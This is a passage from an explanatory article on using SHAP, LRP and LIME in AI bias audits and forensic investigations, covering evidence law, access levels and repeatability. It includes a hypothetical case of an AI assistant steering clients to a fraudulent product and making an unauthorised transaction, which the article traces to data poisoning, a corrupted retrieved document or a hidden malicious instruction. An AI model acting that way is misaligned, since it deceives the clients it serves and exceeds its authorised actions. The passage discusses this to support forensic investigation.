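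In Illinois, amendments in force since January 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to give notice of its use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version starts in January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It does require companies to explain adverse outcomes within 30 days (Bright Defense, *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, 2026).

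The European Union has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and access to essential services, according to DLA Piper. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could make audits easier, because auditors need to know who belongs to each group to compare them.

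None of these laws requires auditors to use feature attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that the AI Act's duty to disclose foreseeable risks covers the instability of SHAP audits when features are collinear. That is the paper's own interpretation, and the duty doesn't yet apply to hiring or lending systems.

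## Choosing an explanation method for a forensic investigation

A bias auditor can average over thousands of decisions, but a forensic investigator often has to explain just one, and an opposing expert may challenge the explanation. That decision may come from an AI tool that analysed evidence, such as a program that flagged a suspect's computer as infected, or from an AI system under investigation, for instance because it made an unauthorised payment.

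People use the term "AI forensics" for both kinds of work. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, note that much of the literature uses it for AI that assists digital investigations. They use it for investigations of AI systems, which they define by three features:

- **Post-incident:** the work starts after something has gone wrong, unlike routine monitoring or a check before launch.
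- **Evidentiary:** the findings must withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute.
- **Access-constrained:** the investigator can rarely examine the whole system.

### Explaining a tool's output

*XAI-CF* (Alam and Altiparmak, 2026) surveys explainable AI in cyber forensics, the analysis of evidence from computers, phones and other devices. According to the survey, analyses by AI tools are difficult to admit in court because the tools are opaque. Developers, analysts, judges, juries and the accused are among those who need explanations. Giving explanations to the accused carries a risk, because details that let someone check a malware detector may also help an attacker evade it.

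An attribution can show an analyst where to look in the original evidence. If a detector flagged a copy of a computer's memory mainly because of signs of injected code, the analyst can search the copy for that code. But the detector can be wrong even when the attribution is faithful, so the court also needs to know how often the detector makes mistakes.

### Investigating an incident

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the other kind of work with a hypothetical case. A financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's language model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the assistant's database, a malicious instruction hidden in its input, a model update or weak controls on transactions.

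Feature attributions could help with some of these possibilities. If most of the attribution for a harmful recommendation went to a retrieved document, the investigator would examine that document first. But if the model had learned from poisoned training data to recommend the product whenever a client mentioned retirement, the attributions might highlight the word "retirement" without showing how the model learned to react to it. Finding that out requires other techniques, such as tracing an output back to influential training examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say even those techniques provide clues, not automatic proof of a cause.

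### What a forensic explanation needs

In both kinds of work, the explanation must be faithful to one output of one version of the model. A method's average score on a benchmark is weak evidence of this, because a method can score well on average but fail on the disputed case. The investigator should therefore run a faithfulness test on that case, using the preserved model.

The investigator also has to explain the output that occurred. A language model that generates its output partly at random may produce a different answer when someone runs it again. One solution is to explain the probability the model assigned to the recorded words, if the investigator can obtain it.

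An opposing expert should be able to repeat the analysis and get the same attributions, apart from rounding differences between computers. If the original model is available, the attributions don't need to be stable across retraining, because the dispute concerns only that model.

Input stability isn't a requirement either, because the case concerns one input. But if a trivial edit changes the attributions a lot, the investigator should find out why:

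1. Compare the model's outputs for the original and edited inputs. If the output also changed sharply, the attributions may be right to change, and the model's sensitivity may be an important finding.
2. If the output barely changed, run the method again on the original input. If the attributions differ between runs, sampling noise may be the cause.
3. If repeated runs agree, test the faithfulness of the attributions at both inputs. In the worked example, basic LRP would fail this test near the kink.

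### How access limits the choice

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access, which largely determine which attribution methods an investigator can use:

| Access | What the investigator has | LRP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights, training data and training process | Possible for neural networks | Possible, including versions that need the model's internals |
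| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents and settings, but not the weights | Not possible on the original model | KernelSHAP, if the model still accepts queries |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside | Not possible on the original model | KernelSHAP, if the model still accepts queries |

Investigators often have access to some parts of a system but not others. An investigator with the model's weights but no training data could still run LRP, which needs no background cases. The investigator could also run SHAP, but would have to find a baseline from another source and defend it.

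Query access also has practical limits. With 2,000 coalitions and a background of 100 cases, one KernelSHAP explanation requires about 200,000 model runs, which take more than five hours at ten queries a second.

A more serious problem is that the provider may have changed the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an output to the model version, settings and retrieved data that produced it. Without one, an investigator can resend old inputs and check whether the outputs match, but matching outputs are weak evidence that the model is unchanged. If an update changed 1% of outputs, 100 randomly chosen old inputs would all still match 37% of the time. The investigator would need about 300 inputs for a 95% chance of finding a difference.

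An investigator without the model's weights could train a substitute on the original model's inputs and outputs, then apply LRP to the substitute. But the attributions would describe the substitute, not the original. As in a bias audit, the two models may rely on different features if the inputs are collinear. Applying KernelSHAP to the original model avoids this problem, provided the version hasn't changed.

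Both methods also need the exact input. For a language model, this includes any hidden instructions and retrieved documents as well as the user's message. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank this assembled text among the evidence that disappears fastest, because it is usually lost after the request unless someone has logged it.

### Records that let an opposing expert repeat the work

With either method, the investigator should preserve the input as the model received it, the software versions and, where possible, the model file. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, lets the other side check that the file hasn't changed. In *AI Forensics*, a 2025/26 master's thesis on face recognition, Scamardo proposes a framework that combines such integrity checks with a chain of custody, the record of who handled each piece of evidence.

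The method's settings matter as much as the model:

- For SHAP, the record should include the estimator, the baseline or background cases, the number of coalitions and the random seed.
- For LRP, it should include the rule and constants for each layer and the exact network code, because the attributions can depend on how someone wrote the network.

A run with a recorded seed can be repeatable and still unrepresentative. Suppose the exact Shapley values of two features are 10 and 9.5 points, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 36% of runs will put the features in the wrong order. An expert who prefers that order has an 89% chance of finding a seed that produces it within five tries, and anyone who repeats the run with that seed will get the same order.

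The opposing expert should therefore run several seeds, not just the recorded one. Averaging 100 runs would reduce the chance of getting the order wrong to about 0.02%. An expert can also avoid random coalitions by evaluating complete layers, as ST-SHAP does, but the result may still differ from the exact Shapley values.

Disclosing the baseline may be difficult if it consists of other people's medical or financial records. The parties could restrict access to those records, or they could use a fictional reference case if they agree that it is a sensible comparison.

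### SHAP and LIME on memory evidence

*An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection*, which provided the example of combined trust scores above, tests explanations of a tool that analyses evidence. The tool is a neural network that classifies snapshots of a Windows computer's memory as harmless or malicious, using 52 numerical features such as counts of running processes and signs of injected code. Half of the 58,596 snapshots in the data are malicious.

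The study compared SHAP and LIME on 100 test snapshots, also half of them malicious:

| Measure | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the top ten features over 20 repetitions | 0.888 | 0.731 |
| Average change in predicted probability after deleting top features | 0.362 | 0.469 |
| Time per explanation | 0.080 s | 0.354 s |

The stability test varied the background cases for SHAP but the random seed for LIME, so the study reports its result as an indication, not a controlled comparison. An opposing expert with complete records would use the same SHAP background and LIME seed, which would remove most of the variation seen in this test. Neither stability score therefore measures what that expert would find. SHAP's score is more useful as a measure of how much its top features depend on the choice of background.

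The study warns against relying on the deletion scores alone because they reflect only one way of removing features, which is to replace the top ones with their median values in the training data. Half of that data is malicious, so the medians don't represent a clean computer. Replacing only some features can also create unrealistic combinations, so a comparison with random deletions would help.

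Even so, LIME's higher score is some evidence that it found more influential features. The two methods' top-ten lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.651, or about eight shared features. An investigator could directly test the few features that appear in only one list for the disputed snapshot.

The choice could also reverse for an investigator who can only query the detector. They couldn't run the version of SHAP used in the study, which needs the network's gradients, but they could run LIME, which needs only queries. The study doesn't include LRP.

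An explanation can't replace an error rate, as the detector's results show. The detector wrongly flagged only 0.03% of harmless snapshots, but if one computer in 10,000 were infected, it would still raise about three false alarms for every real infection it found. The real error rate could also be higher because, according to the study, the results come from a single benchmark and may not hold in actual investigations.

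The record should also include the threshold for calling a snapshot malicious. The study trained the network with five random seeds and chose a threshold for each version, ranging from 0.11 to 0.51. A snapshot with a predicted probability of 0.30 would be called malicious at the lowest threshold but not at the highest.

### Evidence rules in the United States

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering expert testimony must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that Rule 702 also covers AI that a testifying expert uses to reach a conclusion. An expert who relies on SHAP or LRP should therefore expect to defend that method as well as the tool it explains.

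Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. For example, a witness might run a facial-recognition system and present the match without knowing how the system works. In August 2025, the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's standards to such "machine-generated" evidence. Public comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee revised the text for further study instead of advancing the proposal.

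The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its output. Its accompanying note lists questions for judges, including whether someone can reproduce or audit the output and whether the opposing side has access to the system. These questions are closely related to repeatability.

According to the note, courts should usually reject a process that nobody can explain. But the party offering the evidence could overcome this with validation studies showing a low error rate and an expert's account of how the system was trained. Under the draft, evidence from a well-tested tool might therefore be admissible without feature attributions. Attributions alone would probably not be enough, because explaining one output doesn't establish how often the tool is right.

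Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of proposed Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, Rule 702 remains the main federal test for an expert's explanation of an AI output.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a different proposal, in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Furman's committee considers the current rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin argues that the hearsay framework is still well suited to sorting reliable AI evidence from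 unreliable.

Ontario is also drafting civil rules that cover both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the committee expected to have the text in November.

### Incident reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers records and reporting, but not whether a court should admit an explanation. For high-risk systems, Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to Article 12, which requires automatic logs that make it possible to reconstruct how a system functioned, and Article 19, which covers keeping those logs. They also cite Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, and Article 26, which requires organisations that use the systems to inform the provider and the authorities.

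Such logs could preserve the inputs that LRP and SHAP need, but they wouldn't give an outside investigator the weights LRP also needs. The Act doesn't define model version attestation, so a log could leave doubt about which version produced an output.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, including the logging requirements. Stand-alone systems have until December 2027 to comply, and the rest have until August 2028, according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Until then, whether an investigator finds usable logs may depend on the company's own practices.

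Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest that investigators state in an incident report how confident they are in each claim. In their hypothetical case, the provider's finding of poisoned training data gets high confidence because the provider can examine the model and its training data. The firm's reconstruction from logs gets medium confidence, and an outside regulator's findings get low confidence because the model has since changed.

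### Whether forensic use favours LRP

LRP has advantages for an investigator who has the neural network's weights and can justify the propagation rules. It uses no random numbers and works with the values that the network computed for the disputed input. It also doesn't require background cases or unrealistic altered inputs, both of which an opposing expert could attack.

LRP isn't the best choice in every investigation. It can't explain the original model without the model's weights, and it isn't designed for ordinary decision trees, which TreeSHAP can explain without random sampling. LRP also isn't the only repeatable method, since KernelSHAP is repeatable once the expert fixes the background data and coalitions.

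Both methods also depend on choices that an opponent can challenge. For the worked example at (2, 1), all four of these results are perfectly repeatable:

| Method and setting | First input | Second input | Second input's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, $\varepsilon = 0$ | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| LRP, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| SHAP, baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0% |

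Changing $\varepsilon$ does not change the shares here because there is only one neuron. In a deeper network, the choice of LRP rules can change the shares too. SHAP depends on a baseline, which is sometimes useful because the investigator can choose the comparison. If the dispute is over why a lender rejected one applicant and approved another, the approved applicant is a natural baseline.

The LATEC benchmark also does not support a general preference for LRP on faithfulness, because GradientSHAP had a better average rank than LRP for all three kinds of input. Investigators still need to test the methods on each case.

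Sometimes an investigator can answer the question without either method. Suppose a rejected loan applicant's file wrongly records a missed payment. Correcting the record and rerunning the same version of the model shows whether the error changed the decision. The correct value is known, so the investigator doesn't have to choose a baseline. Attributions are more useful when nobody knows which part of the file to check.
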